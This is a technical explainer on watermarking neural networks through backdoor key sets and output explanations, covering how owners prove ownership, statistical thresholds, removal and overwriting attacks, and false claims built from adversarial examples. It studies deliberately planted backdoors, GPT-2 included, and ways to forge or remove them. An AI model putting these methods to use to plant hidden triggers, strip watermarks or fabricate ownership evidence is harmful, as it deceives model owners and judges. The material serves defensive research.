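Even if a watermark leaves accuracy intact, it makes the model give wrong answers to certain inputs by design. Shao and colleagues call this a fatal drawback, because an attacker who discovers the backdoor could use it to get a wrong prediction of their choice. Tests on ordinary images would not reveal the danger, since those images don't contain the trigger.

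The objection is strong when the key is a pattern that can be added to new images. Guo and Potkonjak's marked network, for example, responded to its signature even on new photographs. If a camera system had a similar backdoor triggered by a visible logo, anybody who learned the logo could print it on a sticker and make the system misclassify real objects. Even customers who trusted the owner would have good reason to refuse such a model for any safety-related use, because the secret might leak.

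The security risk is much weaker when the network memorises each key image separately. An attacker who obtains one of Adi and colleagues' abstract pictures can make the network return "automobile" for that picture, and probably for close copies of it. But the picture shows no real object, so there is no correct answer for the attacker to suppress. The attacker also can't use it to make the network misread a photograph of a truck, because the label belongs to the whole picture rather than to a detail that could be copied into the photograph. Some risk may remain, since Adi and colleagues tested accuracy and the survival of the watermark, but not whether marked networks are easier to fool with adversarial examples.

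Shao and colleagues' measurements of harm don't separate these cases well. They define a "harmless degree" as a model's accuracy on ordinary test images and key images together, with the true labels counted as correct. In one CIFAR-10 experiment with 1,024 key images made by adding noise to photographs, a conventional backdoor watermark had a test accuracy of 90.17% but a harmless degree of only 79.93%. The 10.24-point difference is the result of subtracting 1,024 errors from the score on 10,000 test images, so the measure counts every successful key match as harm. It would fall just as far if the key images stayed secret from every user and attacker.

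Their figures for ordinary test accuracy are more informative, and some show harm from stamps. With 64 key images that carried a visible stamp, such as the word "TEST", accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 90.54% to 84.28%. With 256 or 1,024 such images, it stayed above 90%. Perhaps 64 examples were too few for the network to learn that the stamp, rather than the object behind it, was the reason for the wrong label. The comparison did not include a conventional watermark with abstract images, so it provides little evidence about the scheme of Adi and colleagues.

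**Hiding the mark in explanations.** Shao and colleagues avoid wrong labels altogether. Their method, EaaW, trains the network to return the correct label for the key image and hides a message in the way the network's confidence depends on different parts of that image. The owner reads the message as follows:

1. Divide the key image into as many parts as the message has bits.
2. Make many copies of the image and black out a random selection of parts in each.
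3. Send the copies to the model and record the probability it gives to the correct class each time.
4. Use a linear regression to estimate how much each part raises or lowers that probability. A positive estimate stands for one value of the bit, and a negative estimate for the other.

To plant the message, the owner replaces the key loss with a penalty on estimates that have the wrong sign. If *e*<sub>i</sub> is the estimate for part *i* and *b*<sub>i</sub> is the desired bit, written as 1 or −1, the penalty is

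$$\sum_i \max(0,\; \varepsilon - e_i b_i).$$

A part stops adding to the penalty once its estimate has the right sign and a size of at least ε. The ordinary loss includes the key image with its correct label, so it doesn't conflict directly with the penalty.

With an abstract key image and a 256-bit message, the marked CIFAR-10 network was as accurate as the unmarked one, at 90.54%. This supports the claim that the method is harmless, but other settings gave worse results. A 1,024-bit message in an image with a black border reduced accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes from 76.38% to 72.84%. For GPT-2, Shao and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. On Wikipedia text, a 128-bit message raised it by 18%, from 43.33 to 51.09. Correct labels remove the backdoor that an attacker could exploit, but the owner still has to change the weights, which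 can make the model worse.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-lossless Black-box Model Watermarking*, object to joint training in general because there is no reliable theoretical proof that learning the key set leaves the main task unaffected, even when test results are good. They instead put the watermark in the software that receives queries and returns the model's answers, so the owner doesn't retrain the model.

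The software and the owner share a secret key. To test a service, the owner writes a prompt and uses the key to compute a message authentication code, a short tag that is practically impossible to produce without the key. The owner converts the tag into text and adds it to the end of the prompt. The software checks every prompt for a valid tag and, if it finds one, replaces the model's answer with a statement of ownership, such as "I am model B from owner A!" Otherwise it returns the answer unchanged.

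Zhao and colleagues prove that this design doesn't make the model worse for ordinary users, provided that the authentication code is secure. An ordinary prompt could receive the wrong answer only if it happened to end in a valid tag. Anyone who could find such prompts without the secret could also forge tags, which a secure code makes practically impossible. For the same reason, seeing one tagged prompt doesn't help an attacker create another.

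The method that offers this guarantee has a much narrower use. Zhao and colleagues consider a dishonest app developer who buys access to a model and presents it as their own. The developer's queries still pass through the owner's software, so tagged prompts can trigger the watermark. If a thief copies the weights and runs them on another server without that software, the owner's tagged prompts receive ordinary answers. An owner who wants to recognise a copied model file still has to train the watermark into the weights and rely on testing to show how little this affects the model's performance.

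## How querying a suspect model tests for the watermark

To test a suspect model, the owner sends it the key images, counts how many of its answers match the key labels, and compares the count with a decision threshold. Choosing the threshold is the hard part. It has to be below a perfect score, because a thief may have altered the copy, but above the number of labels that an honest competitor's model could plausibly match by chance.

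### Why random labels make luck predictable

If the key labels are random, the owner can calculate the probability of chance matches without knowing anything about the suspect model. Suppose a competitor has built a ten-class model without ever seeing the key set, and it returns "frog" for the first key image. The owner drew that image's label uniformly from the ten classes, so the label is "frog" with probability 1/10. The probability of a match would be the same if the model had returned any other class. The owner drew each label independently, so a match on one image doesn't make a match on the next any more likely.

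The number of matches, *X*, therefore follows a binomial distribution, like the number of sixes in a series of dice rolls. With *q* key images and *C* classes, the probability of at least *m* matches is

$$P(X \ge m) = \sum_{i=m}^{q} \binom{q}{i}\left(\frac{1}{C}\right)^{i}\left(1-\frac{1}{C}\right)^{q-i}.$$

Because the owner draws the labels at random, the test doesn't need Adi and colleagues' assumption that an unmarked network returns each class equally often.

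The labels do have to be independent of the suspect model, so the formula doesn't apply if a claimant copied them from its answers.

The unmarked networks tested by Adi and colleagues matched the key labels about as often as the formula predicts. For 100 key images, the formula predicts about ten matches on CIFAR-10, one on CIFAR-100 and 0.1 on ImageNet, and the networks matched seven, one and none. Seven or fewer matches on CIFAR-10 would occur by chance about a fifth of the time.

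### A claim based on 20 keys

Darvish Rouhani and colleagues accept a claim only if the probability that an unrelated model would do as well is below 0.001. For 20 keys and ten classes, their threshold is 13 mismatches. The owner may claim a model that makes fewer, which means it must match at least eight keys. An unrelated model matches eight or more with a probability of about 0.0004. Seven matches would not be enough, because the probability of seven or more is 0.0024.

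Their paper is confusing on this point. The text defines the random variable in the formula as the number of matches, but the formula gives each counted answer a probability of 1 − 1/*C*, which is the chance of a mismatch. The published thresholds also count mismatches. It is easier to state the rule in terms of matches:

1. Before querying the model, choose the highest acceptable probability of a false positive, such as 0.001.
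2. Find the smallest *m* for which *P*(*X* ≥ *m*) is below that value.
3. Send the key images, and claim the model only if it matches at least *m* labels.

A chance of 1/10 per key is slightly too low for DeepSigns, because the owner discards any key whose label the unmarked model already returned. If that model classified a noise image as "frog", the owner keeps the key only if its label is one of the other nine classes. A competitor's model that also returns "frog" can't match the kept key, but one that returns "truck" matches with probability 1/9. If the competitor's model returns a different class from the owner's unmarked model on all 20 images, the probability of eight or more matches rises to about 0.0008, which is still within the limit.

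The owner also discards keys that the marked model failed to learn, and this could skew the labels further. If most networks score a noise image slightly higher for "frog" than for "truck", the marked model may learn "frog" more easily as its label. The remaining labels would then be somewhat more likely to match the predictions of a competitor's model. The size of this effect depends on what fraction of the keys the owner discards. If the marked model learned 99% of the candidates, as DeepSigns recommends, the chance of a match on each key can't rise much above 11%. If it learned only half, that chance could in the worst case double to about 22%, and the probability of a false positive would be about 6%. An owner who uses this filter should therefore train until the model has learned nearly all the candidates.

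### How many keys the owner needs

Adi and colleagues let the suspect model miss a share ε of the key labels, so it passes with a match rate of at least 1 − ε. They want an unrelated model to pass with a probability of at most 2<sup>−*n*</sup>, and the conference version of their paper says that this requires more than

$$\frac{n \ln 2}{\frac{1}{C} + \varepsilon - 1}$$

key images. This can't be right. With ten classes and ε = 0.1, the denominator is −0.8, so the required number is negative and any key set would do. The denominator is negative whenever the required match rate is higher than the rate expected by chance, as it must be in any useful test.

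They say that they used Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent quantities is likely to stray from its expected value. For the match rate, it states that

$$P\left(\frac{X}{q} \ge \frac{1}{C} + t\right) \le e^{-2qt^2}.$$

The required match rate exceeds the chance rate by *t* = 1 − ε − 1/*C*. Setting the right-hand side to at most 2<sup>−*n*</sup> and solving for *q* gives the correct bound:

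$$q \ge \frac{n \ln 2}{2\left(1 - \varepsilon - \frac{1}{C}\right)^2}.$$

Suppose an owner with a ten-class model wants a false positive probability of at most 2<sup>−40</sup>, about one in a trillion, and tolerates 10% mismatches. Then *t* is 0.8, and the bound gives 27.7/1.28, or 22 keys after rounding up. If the owner tolerates 50% mismatches, the bound gives 87 keys. Hoeffding's inequality is convenient but overestimates the number of keys needed. In the 10% case, the exact binomial formula shows that 15 are enough.

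The owner therefore needs only a few keys to recognise an intact copy, but more to recognise a damaged one. The share of keys matched by chance varies less in a longer test, so the threshold can be a smaller share of the total. The table gives the number of matches needed to keep the probability of a false positive below 0.001.

| Classes | Matches needed with 20 keys | Matches needed with 100 keys |
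|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 66 |
| 10 | 8 | 21 |
| 100 | 4 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 3 |

If a thief damages a ten-class model so badly that it returns each key label with a probability of only 30%, a test with 20 keys catches the copy 23% of the time, and a test with 100 keys catches it 98% of the time. The table also shows that models with few classes are hard to protect this way. A model that only sorts scans into "healthy" and "ill" matches half the labels by chance, so a copy must retain most of the watermark for the test to detect it.

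MPAI's fixed threshold of 40% is stricter than necessary for a ten-class model with 100 random keys, where an unrelated model would have a probability of about 3 × 10<sup>−15</sup> of reaching it. With two classes, most unrelated models would pass, so the same threshold would be useless.

### Thresholds measured on real models

The binomial formula applies only to random labels, so for other key sets the owner has to measure how unmarked models respond. Lukas and colleagues noticed that many watermarking papers give no method for choosing a threshold, so they measured thresholds themselves. For each scheme, they generated 100 key sets of 100 keys and tested them on 30 unmarked CIFAR-10 models and 20 unmarked ImageNet models. They then fitted a normal distribution to the match rates and chose the threshold that an unmarked model would exceed 5% of the time.

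| Type of key set | CIFAR-10 threshold | ImageNet threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract images with random labels | 0.150 | 0.007 |
| Unrelated images with one shared label | 0.149 | 0.007 |
| Stamped photographs with one shared label | 0.072 | 0.002 |
| Noisy photographs with one shared label | 0.487 | 0.023 |
| Adversarial examples with correct labels | 0.533 | 0.716 |

For random labels, the theoretical and measured thresholds agree closely. A normal approximation to the binomial distribution gives thresholds of 0.149 for CIFAR-10 and 0.006 for ImageNet. The owner could therefore derive the threshold theoretically, as Lukas and colleagues remark, instead of measuring it. This is a practical advantage because few owners have the resources to train dozens of extra models just to calibrate a test.

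The noisy photographs needed a much higher threshold on CIFAR-10, at least in the least favourable setting tried. The likely reason is that an unmarked network tends to give many noisy images the same label. In the extreme case, each network would put them all in one class. If the owner chose a single random label for the whole key set, nine out of ten networks would match nothing and the tenth would match everything. The average match rate would still be 10%, but the results would vary ten times as much as with a separate random label for each image.

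A fitted normal distribution can be misleading in such a case. It would put the 5% threshold at 0.59, but 10% of the networks would exceed it, each with a perfect score. A shared label doesn't always have this effect. With the unrelated images, which were handwritten characters, it gave almost the same threshold as random labels. An owner who uses a shared label therefore has to measure the effect, and should look at the worst results as well as the average.

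The adversarial examples, which come from frontier stitching, have high thresholds because their key labels are correct.

Lukas and colleagues chose the 5% level to compare how well watermarks survive attacks. It is too lenient for an accusation of theft, because the test would wrongly flag one honest competitor in 20. With 100 random keys and ten classes, tightening the limit from 5% to 0.1% raises the number of matches needed from 16 to 21.

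Darvish Rouhani and colleagues also tried their keys on six unmarked models, three with the same design as the marked model and three with different designs. The test identified none of them as a copy. This is only weak evidence of a low false positive rate, because a test with a 10% rate would still make no errors in six trials 53% of the time. To show by experiment alone that the rate is below 0.001, with 95% confidence, they would have needed to test about 3,000 unmarked models without an error. The main reason to expect a low rate is that the key labels are random.

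### What a yes-or-no result leaves out

The DeepSigns test outputs 1 if the watermark is present and 0 if it isn't, which discards useful information. A model that matches eight of 20 labels and one that matches all 20 both get a 1, although the first result has a one in 2,400 probability of occurring by chance and the second has a one in 10<sup>20</sup> probability. A result of 0 can also mislead, because a model with seven matches gets a 0 but is still suspicious. An owner who reports the number of matches lets other people judge the strength of the evidence.

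The owner should also account for how many models they have tested. Suppose they test 1,000 services with the 20-key rule, and only one is a copy. They would expect 0.4 false positives among the other 999. Even if the test always detects the copy, about 29% of its positive results would be wrong on average. Requiring 11 matches instead of eight would reduce the expected number of false positives to less than 0.001. An owner who searches widely therefore needs a stricter threshold than one who already has a reason to suspect a particular company.

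Finally, a yes-or-no result carries no message, such as the identity of the customer who leaked the model.

Researchers disagree on whether a key set can carry more than one bit. Darvish Rouhani and colleagues write that the output layer can hold only a one-bit watermark, while Lukas and colleagues classify the scheme of Adi and colleagues as multi-bit. A label drawn from ten classes can carry up to log<sub>2</sub> 10, or 3.3, bits, so 100 labels could in principle carry 332. The output layer does not prevent an owner from planting the same 100 images in each customer's copy with a newly drawn list of labels for each customer. Any two lists would agree on only about ten labels. The owner could then query a leaked model once and compare its answers with all the lists. With 1,000 customers, this would give an unrelated model up to 1,000 times as many chances of a false match, so the threshold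 would have to be higher.

### BlackMarks: one bit per key image

Chen, Darvish Rouhani and Koushanfar (2019), in *BlackMarks*, designed a watermark specifically to carry a message through predicted labels. The message is a string of bits, and each key image carries one of them:

1. Run training images from every class through the unmarked model and average its output scores for each class. Use these averages to sort the classes into two groups of similar classes. One group stands for 0 and the other for 1.
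2. For a bit with the value 0, take an image from a class in the 0 group and alter it so that the unmarked model assigns it to a class in the 1 group. Keep its original class as the key label. For a bit with the value 1, swap the groups.
3. Fine-tune the model on the key images and ordinary training data, with an additional penalty for each answer in the wrong group.
4. Discard keys that the marked model gets wrong, or that any of four unmarked versions gets right. These are the original model and three fine-tuned variants of it.

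To read the message from a suspect model, the owner sends it the key images and notes which group each answer belongs to. For example, if "truck" and "automobile" are both in the 0 group, either answer gives a 0. The owner claims the model only if every bit is correct.

Like frontier stitching, this method uses the images' original classes as key labels, so an independent network that the alterations don't fool will return the owner's message. Chen and colleagues tested six unmarked models on each of three data sets, and none matched the message perfectly. With a 50-bit message, the unmarked MNIST models got between four and 13 bits wrong, and one ImageNet model got only one wrong. If each bit had been equally likely to be right or wrong, the probability of one error or fewer would have been about 5 × 10<sup>−14</sup>.

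This makes it hard for the owner to set a sensible threshold. Allowing one error would have wrongly identified the ImageNet model as stolen, but allowing none lets a thief evade detection by changing a single bit, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Measurements by Lukas and colleagues suggest the same problem, since BlackMarks needed a threshold of 0.62 on CIFAR-10 and 0.81 on ImageNet even with a false positive rate of 5%.

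### GradSigns: a message in the model's sensitivity

GradSigns, a method by Aramoon and colleagues, hides a message in how the model's confidence changes when someone slightly alters an image. It uses ordinary photographs with their correct labels. It requires a service that returns probabilities, because the changes in confidence are usually too small to affect the predicted class.

The owner picks a class, such as airplanes, and a random set of pixel colour values to carry the message. For each value, the gradient measures how much the loss rises or falls when that value increases slightly. The owner averages the gradients over several airplane images. As in the scheme of Uchida and colleagues, a secret random matrix turns these averages into bits, and an extra term in the training loss adjusts the model until the bits match the message.

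An outsider can't compute the gradients directly but can estimate them from the model's answers. If *J*(*x*) is the loss for image *x*, and *x*′ is the same image with one input value increased by a small amount *h*, the gradient for that value is approximately

$$\frac{J(x') - J(x)}{h}.$$

The owner can work out the loss from the probability that the service reports for "airplane". Each image takes one query for the original and one for every altered version. The 32-bit message for CIFAR-10 used 256 input values and 50 images, so it needs 50 × 257, or 12,850, queries. A key set needs 20 or 100 queries. Making 12,850 queries may be acceptable if the owner has bought a copy of the suspect software, but it could be a problem with a service that charges for every query or detects unusual traffic.

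Aramoon and colleagues normally set *h* to 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1, but an ordinary image file stores colour values in steps of about 0.004. If a service accepts only such files, the owner has to use larger changes. Aramoon and colleagues recovered the message with larger values of *h* in some of their experiments.

GradSigns has a statistical advantage over BlackMarks because an unrelated model matches each bit of a randomly drawn message with probability 1/2, whatever its gradients are. The binomial formula applies again, with two classes instead of ten. Aramoon and colleagues set the limit for false positives at 0.003, so a claim needs at least 14 correct bits out of 16, 25 out of 32, or 44 out of 64. A damaged copy can therefore get up to 20 bits of a 64-bit message wrong and still count as a copy.

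### Using more than the top answer

Many services return several likely classes, often with their probabilities. The simplest way to use this information is to count a match whenever the key label is among the model's *k* most probable classes. This raises the chance of an accidental match from 1/*C* to *k*/*C*.

Counting a match whenever the key label is among the model's first five choices can help when the model has many classes. Adi and colleagues retrained a marked ImageNet network to classify CIFAR-10 images and then tested it for the watermark. The network gave the key label as its first choice for 24% of the key images and among its first five for 52%. Chance alone would give 0.1% and 0.5%, so either result is overwhelming evidence. But the test needed the network's original 1,000-class output layer, which a thief selling a ten-class service would have replaced. With ten classes,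 counting the first five choices would raise the chance rate to 50%, and the owner would need 66 matches out of 100 instead of 21.

Hu, Chen and colleagues, in *Revisiting Black-Box Model Ownership Verification through Information Theory*, argue that a single label often has no room for a watermark at all. They consider key images that belong to the model's normal subject, such as rotated photographs, so the predicted label *Ŷ* has to convey both the image's true class *Y*<sub>sem</sub> and the owner's key label *Y*<sub>w</sub>. Mutual information, written *I*, measures how many bits one quantity reveals about another. They prove that

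$$I(\hat{Y}; Y_w \mid Y_{\text{sem}}) \le \log C - I(\hat{Y}; Y_{\text{sem}}).$$

With ten equally common classes, a label holds at most 3.3 bits. A model that always returns the true class uses all of them, leaving none for the watermark. For example, given a photograph of a truck, the model can return "truck" or a different key label, but not both.

In one experiment, researchers planted 250 rotated photographs from one CIFAR-10 class in a network with an accuracy of 93.83%. When all the images had the same wrong label, accuracy fell to 82.52%. This 11-point loss is roughly what you would expect if the network had stopped recognising that whole class, which makes up a tenth of the test images. When each image had a separate random label, accuracy fell only to 91.55%, but the watermark was easy to remove.

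The bound is much less of a problem for abstract pictures because they have no true class, so the owner can freely choose their labels for the watermark. Hu and colleagues accept that such keys do little harm to accuracy, but object that a thief can remove them without harming the model's performance on its normal task.

TOPMark leaves the top answer unchanged and uses the probabilities of the other classes. If a model gives an image a 90% probability of being a truck, 6% a ship and 4% a frog, it could swap the last two figures and still give the right answer. The owner assigns each key image a bit and trains the model to encode it in these smaller probabilities. To read a bit, the owner removes the top class, uses a secret key to divide the remaining classes into two groups, and averages the probabilities in each group. The two averages determine the bit. Averaging lets the method work with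 different values of *k* and smooths out small errors in the reported probabilities.

Hu and colleagues report that TOPMark reduced performance by at most 0.3% and that they detected the watermark in 99.5% of cases on average after attempts to remove it. If the bits are random, an unrelated model matches about half of them by chance, so an ownership claim needs many more matches than one based on ten-class labels. The test also depends on what the suspect service returns. If it returns only the top class, the owner can't read a TOPMark watermark but can still use an ordinary key set.

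## Proving a claim to a third party, and false claims

A perfect match rate doesn't by itself prove a claim to a judge, because a false claimant can query the suspect model and use its answers as the key labels. The judge can't tell these labels from random ones by looking at them.

In *MeMark*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of fraud on a spiking neural network, whose units communicate through brief pulses. Their watermark holds 32 bits in the network's internal states and another 32 in its outputs, and a claim needs at least 22 correct bits in each. A key chosen honestly at random matched 13 internal bits and 20 output bits of an unmarked network. When the claimant inspected the network first and chose the key to fit, all 64 bits matched.

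### Fixing the keys before a dispute

An owner can prove the key set's age by publishing a commitment early. Publishing the images and labels themselves would also prove it, but would show thieves what to remove. One simple way to make the commitment is to join each key label to a long random string and hash the result with a function such as SHA-256. The owner posts the hashes on a dated public record and keeps the labels and strings secret. In a dispute, the owner reveals both, and the judge recomputes the hashes to check that they match the record.

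The commitment is binding because the owner can't find a different label and string that give the same hash. The random string also keeps the label hidden. Without it, anyone could hash all ten possible labels and see which hash matched the record.

A cheat who copies the answers of a competitor's model can also publish a commitment, but only after gaining access to that model. If the competitor can show that the model has an earlier date, the claim fails. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, also put the claimant's identity and the original model into the commitment. Including the identity prevents somebody who learns the key set in court from presenting the old commitment as their own. Owners may not have taken these precautions, as Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model with such a timestamp.

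### Three algorithms and a theorem

Adi and colleagues built commitments into a formal scheme with three algorithms:

1. KeyGen draws *n* key images with wrong labels and makes a separate commitment to each image and each label. The images, labels and random strings form the secret marking key. The 2*n* commitments form the public verification key.
2. Mark trains the key set into the model.
3. Verify takes both keys and a suspect model. It accepts the claim if every key label is wrong for its image, every commitment agrees with the revealed values, and the model returns all but a share ε of the key labels.

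Verify requires wrong labels because a claimant could otherwise commit to photographs of trucks labelled "truck" and claim ownership of every accurate vehicle classifier. Abstract pictures pass this check automatically because they have no correct label.

By the theorem, the scheme is secure if the commitments are secure and the backdoor is "strong". In that case the mark preserves accuracy, nobody can remove it without a lot of computation, and nobody can forge a claim, in advance or from the public commitments.

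The proof has to show that publishing the commitments doesn't help a thief remove the mark. Adi and colleagues do this by replacing the real commitments, one at a time, with commitments to an unrelated key set. Because the commitments hide their contents, the thief can't notice the change and must be just as able to remove the mark without the real ones.

The assumption of a strong backdoor is much more demanding. It requires that two randomly drawn key sets almost never share an image, which is easy to arrange, and that the backdoor persist. Persistence means that if a procedure removes the backdoor in time *t* and leaves the model accurate, the same procedure would also produce an accurate model in time *t* from any other starting point, including a useless model. Removing the backdoor would then take as much work as training from scratch, so a thief who could do it could train a model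 instead of stealing one.

The theorem therefore proves that the watermark is as hard to remove as the backdoor, but it doesn't prove that ordinary training creates backdoors that are hard to remove. Adi and colleagues support the claim that it does with fine-tuning experiments, which can only show that particular attacks fail. The definition limits the thief's computing time but assumes they can look up the correct label for any image, whereas real thieves are often short of labelled data.

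### Checking a claim more than once

Running Verify gives the judge the entire marking key. If the judge doesn't keep it secret, a thief could use it to train the watermark away, so the key set can't be relied on again. Spare key sets only postpone the problem, since a model can hold a limited number of them.

Adi and colleagues sketch a way to allow unlimited public checks using a zero-knowledge argument, which lets one party convince another that a statement is true without disclosing anything else. The owner would prove that the suspect model returns the committed labels without revealing the images or the labels.

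The check for wrong labels is the difficult part because it takes human judgement, and a person can't tell whether a label is wrong without seeing the photograph. The sketch gets around this with cut-and-choose, in which the owner reveals a random part of the key set as a sample of its quality.

Suppose the owner wants about 100 secret keys. They commit to 200, and the verifier tosses a coin for each one. The owner reveals the keys that come up heads, and the verifier checks that their labels are wrong. A cheat who included one correctly labelled key, such as a truck labelled "truck", would escape detection half the time. A cheat who included more than 50 would escape only if the coins for all of them came up tails, which has a probability below 2<sup>−50</sup>. The verifier can therefore be confident that at least about half of the unrevealed keys have wrong labels.

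The owner can also do this without a verifier present by hashing the commitments and using the bits of the hash as coin tosses. The owner then trains only the unrevealed keys into the model. In a dispute, they give a zero-knowledge argument that they can open the remaining commitments and that the model returns the committed labels for all but a fraction ε of those keys. If only half of those keys are valid, all the mismatches could fall among the valid ones, so the guarantee weakens from ε to 2ε. Committing to more keys at the start brings it back towards ε.

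Adi and colleagues left an efficient version of this proof as an open problem. A more basic obstacle for black-box verification is that the owner and the verifier both need the suspect model's weights, because they have to write the model's computation into the statement they are checking. If the suspect offers only an online service, the owner still has to send it the key images, and the suspect can record them.

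### Two watermarks in one model

A thief can also add their own key set to the stolen model. The model then gives the expected labels on both parties' key sets, and the judge has to work out which set was added first.

Adi and colleagues simulated a false claim by training a new set of 100 images into models that had carried a watermark from the start of training. They used as many epochs for the new set as for the original one and then fine-tuned the models. After fine-tuning, the match rate of the original watermark improved, while that of the new one fell sharply. A judge might therefore fine-tune a disputed model and see which watermark's match rate falls. This test would be less informative if the owner had also added their watermark to a finished model, since both watermarks would then have been added in the same way.

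Darvish Rouhani and colleagues ran a similar overwriting test on DeepSigns. After the attack, the models mismatched an average of 8.3 to 9.2 of the 20 labels in the original key set, well below the threshold of 13. They still matched about 11 labels, more than the eight required. An unrelated ten-class model has less than a one-in-a-million chance of matching 11 or more, so the evidence remained strong despite the loss of almost half the labels.

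More recently, Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers*, planted 50 keys in each model and then had an attacker train in 50 more. In conventional neural networks, both the owner's and the attacker's watermarks passed the test in every run, even with a false positive limit of 0.001. The owner's average match count stayed between 49.3 and 50, while the attacker's reached 18.7 to 31.7.

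The attacker did better against hyperdimensional classifiers, which represent each class by one long vector and choose the class whose vector most resembles the input. In the two types that learn from their mistakes, the attacker matched at least 48 keys on average, and the owner's count fell to between 14 and 38.3. On a data set of smartphone movements, the owner failed the stricter test in one of three runs of the AdaptHD classifier, although accuracy fell by only 1.2 percentage points on average. Poursiami and colleagues' conclusion that an attacker can't erase the owner's mark without ruining the model's accuracy is therefore slightly too strong.

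If the thief has trained a rival watermark into the model, the owner can also produce the original, which contains the owner's watermark but not the thief's. The thief's copies all contain both, unless the thief has removed the owner's. This argument fails if the thief instead made keys by recording the original model's answers to some odd images. The original would then match those keys too, and only the dates of the commitments could settle the dispute.

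### False claims prepared in advance

An early date proves that the claimant chose the keys before the suspect model existed, but the claimant may still have chosen them dishonestly. Liu and colleagues showed that an accuser can prepare keys that will match models nobody has built yet. The attack uses adversarial examples, which often fool networks other than the ones they were made for:

1. Train a model on data similar to what future competitors will use, along with several independent models that stand in for those competitors.
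2. Take ordinary photographs and alter them until these models misclassify them.
3. Use the resulting wrong classes as key labels, publish a timestamped commitment, and wait for a competitor to release a model.

For a photograph with the correct label *y*, the accuser looks for an altered version *x̂* that maximises

$$J(F_A(\hat{x}), y) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J(F_i(\hat{x}), y),$$

where *J* is the loss, *F*<sub>A</sub> is the accuser's model, and *F*<sub>1</sub> to *F*<sub>N</sub> are the independent models. A high loss means that the models no longer recognise the object. The alteration proceeds in 100 small steps and changes no colour value by more than 16, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 255. People can still easily recognise the object, so the judge will agree that the key label is wrong, as Verify requires.

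Adi and colleagues proved that nobody can prepare a key set for models they haven't seen, but their proof assumes that an accurate model will also be accurate on whatever real images the attacker commits to. Adversarial examples violate this assumption because the attacker selects them for the mistakes they cause, so the theorem does not rule out false claims that use them.

Liu and colleagues tested the attack with 100 keys per claim. For CIFAR-10, they split the training images in half, trained the accuser's model on one half and the innocent suspect's model on the other, and gave the models different designs. They did the same with ten classes from ImageNet.

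They also considered three ways a judge might set the decision threshold. The judge could train several unrelated models and use the highest match rate among them, which favours accusers. The judge could instead make several extracted copies of a marked model and use the lowest match rate among those, which favours suspects. As a compromise, the judge could average the match rates of both groups. The table shows the results for the scheme of Adi and colleagues.

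| Data set | Threshold from unrelated models | Averaged threshold | Threshold from extracted copies | Innocent model's match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 29% | 48% | 94.3% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 15% | 23.5% | 32% | 72.6% |
| CelebA faces | 25.7% | 42.4% | 59% | 68.4% |

The false claims succeeded under all three policies. Raising the threshold would not solve the problem, because a judge who required a match above 94.3% on CIFAR-10 would also reject valid claims against real copies, some of which matched only 48%. Liu and colleagues also attacked five other ownership schemes, and the false claims exceeded the averaged threshold every time.

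The innocent model in the CelebA test was Amazon Rekognition, a commercial service that detects features of faces. Liu and colleagues could only query it and knew neither its design nor its training data. It's impressive that the attack worked under these conditions, but the margin was small. With only two classes, the binomial test would require 66 matches out of 100, and the false claims averaged 68.4.

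The attack takes little computation. Creating the CIFAR-10 keys took about 14 minutes on one graphics processor, and training each of the ten stand-in models took 18 minutes. The accuser's own model can also be less accurate than the one they claim, since an accuser with a 75% accurate model could still beat the averaged threshold against a suspect model that was 86.3% accurate. The accuser does need data similar to the suspect's, so a company that trains on rare or private data may be harder to accuse.

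Without timestamps, the accuser can wait for the suspect model to appear and tailor the adversarial examples to it. The examples then don't have to fool any other model, which makes the fraud easier to commit and harder to detect.

### What the judge can check

The best test for this fraud is to try the keys on models that nobody could have stolen. Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge train several independent models and reject the claim if all of them match. Keys designed to fool every model would fail this test because they would match the judge's models too, while honest random keys would pass. An accuser who could query the judge's models often enough might craft keys that don't match them, so the judge would have to limit the number of claims or charge for them. The test works only in combination with timestamps, because the accuser could also evade it by tailoring keys to a single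 suspect model.

The judge could instead choose the key set and give it to the owner before training. This would stop the accuser from picking convenient images, but every owner would have to involve the judge for every model, even though few models end up in a dispute. A cryptographic proof that the owner followed the correct procedure wouldn't be enough, because it could cover the later calculations but not the initial choice of images, where the fraud takes place.

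Companies can also protect their own models by training them on adversarial examples with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the match rate of a false claim from 94.3% to 32.5%, but the claim would still have succeeded under the averaged threshold of 29%. The training also lowered the model's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%, and it takes three to 30 times as long as ordinary training.

### Keys derived from a secret

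Another response is to compute the keys from a short secret, so that the claimant can't choose them individually. Computing only the labels this way isn't enough. DAWN, one of the schemes that Liu and colleagues attacked, computes each label from a secret and the image. They altered the images until other models returned the computed labels, and an innocent CIFAR-10 model matched 69.3% of them. This exceeded the averaged threshold of 38.5% but not the strictest threshold of 76%.

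*ChainMarks* (Choi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives the images as well. The owner hashes a secret seed to produce an image that looks like noise, then hashes that image to get the next one, and repeats this until the chain has, say, 100 images. The labels come from the owner's digital signature, written as a number with one digit for each image's label. With ten classes, for example, a signature that begins 307 gives the first three images the labels 3, 0 and 7.

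If an accuser alters an image to fool a model, the image no longer fits into the hash chain. Gradient descent can't find an alteration that fits, because there is no way to tell from a hash function's output which change to the input would bring it closer to a desired value. The chain also lets the owner easily reveal only some of the images, starting from the end. Nobody can run the hash backwards, so the earlier images stay secret for later disputes.

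The decision threshold is much weaker than the chain. For a CIFAR-10 model, Choi and colleagues accept 14 matches out of 100 and calculate that a random guess would reach this threshold with probability 2.45 × 10<sup>−12</sup>, but the binomial formula gives about 12% for random labels.

The difference arises because networks tend to give noise images the same label. Choi and colleagues measured a network that put 99.62% of them in one class, so the number of matches almost exactly equals the number of labels the signature assigns to that class. They calculate that this number has an expected value of ten and a standard deviation of about 0.5, but random digits don't divide so evenly, and the true standard deviation is 3. About one signature in eight assigns that class to at least 14 images, and its holder could claim the model with almost any seed. Choi and colleagues also suggest revealing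 only 20 images and requiring 14 matches. This rule is far better, because an unrelated model would pass with a probability of about 2 × 10<sup>−10</sup>.

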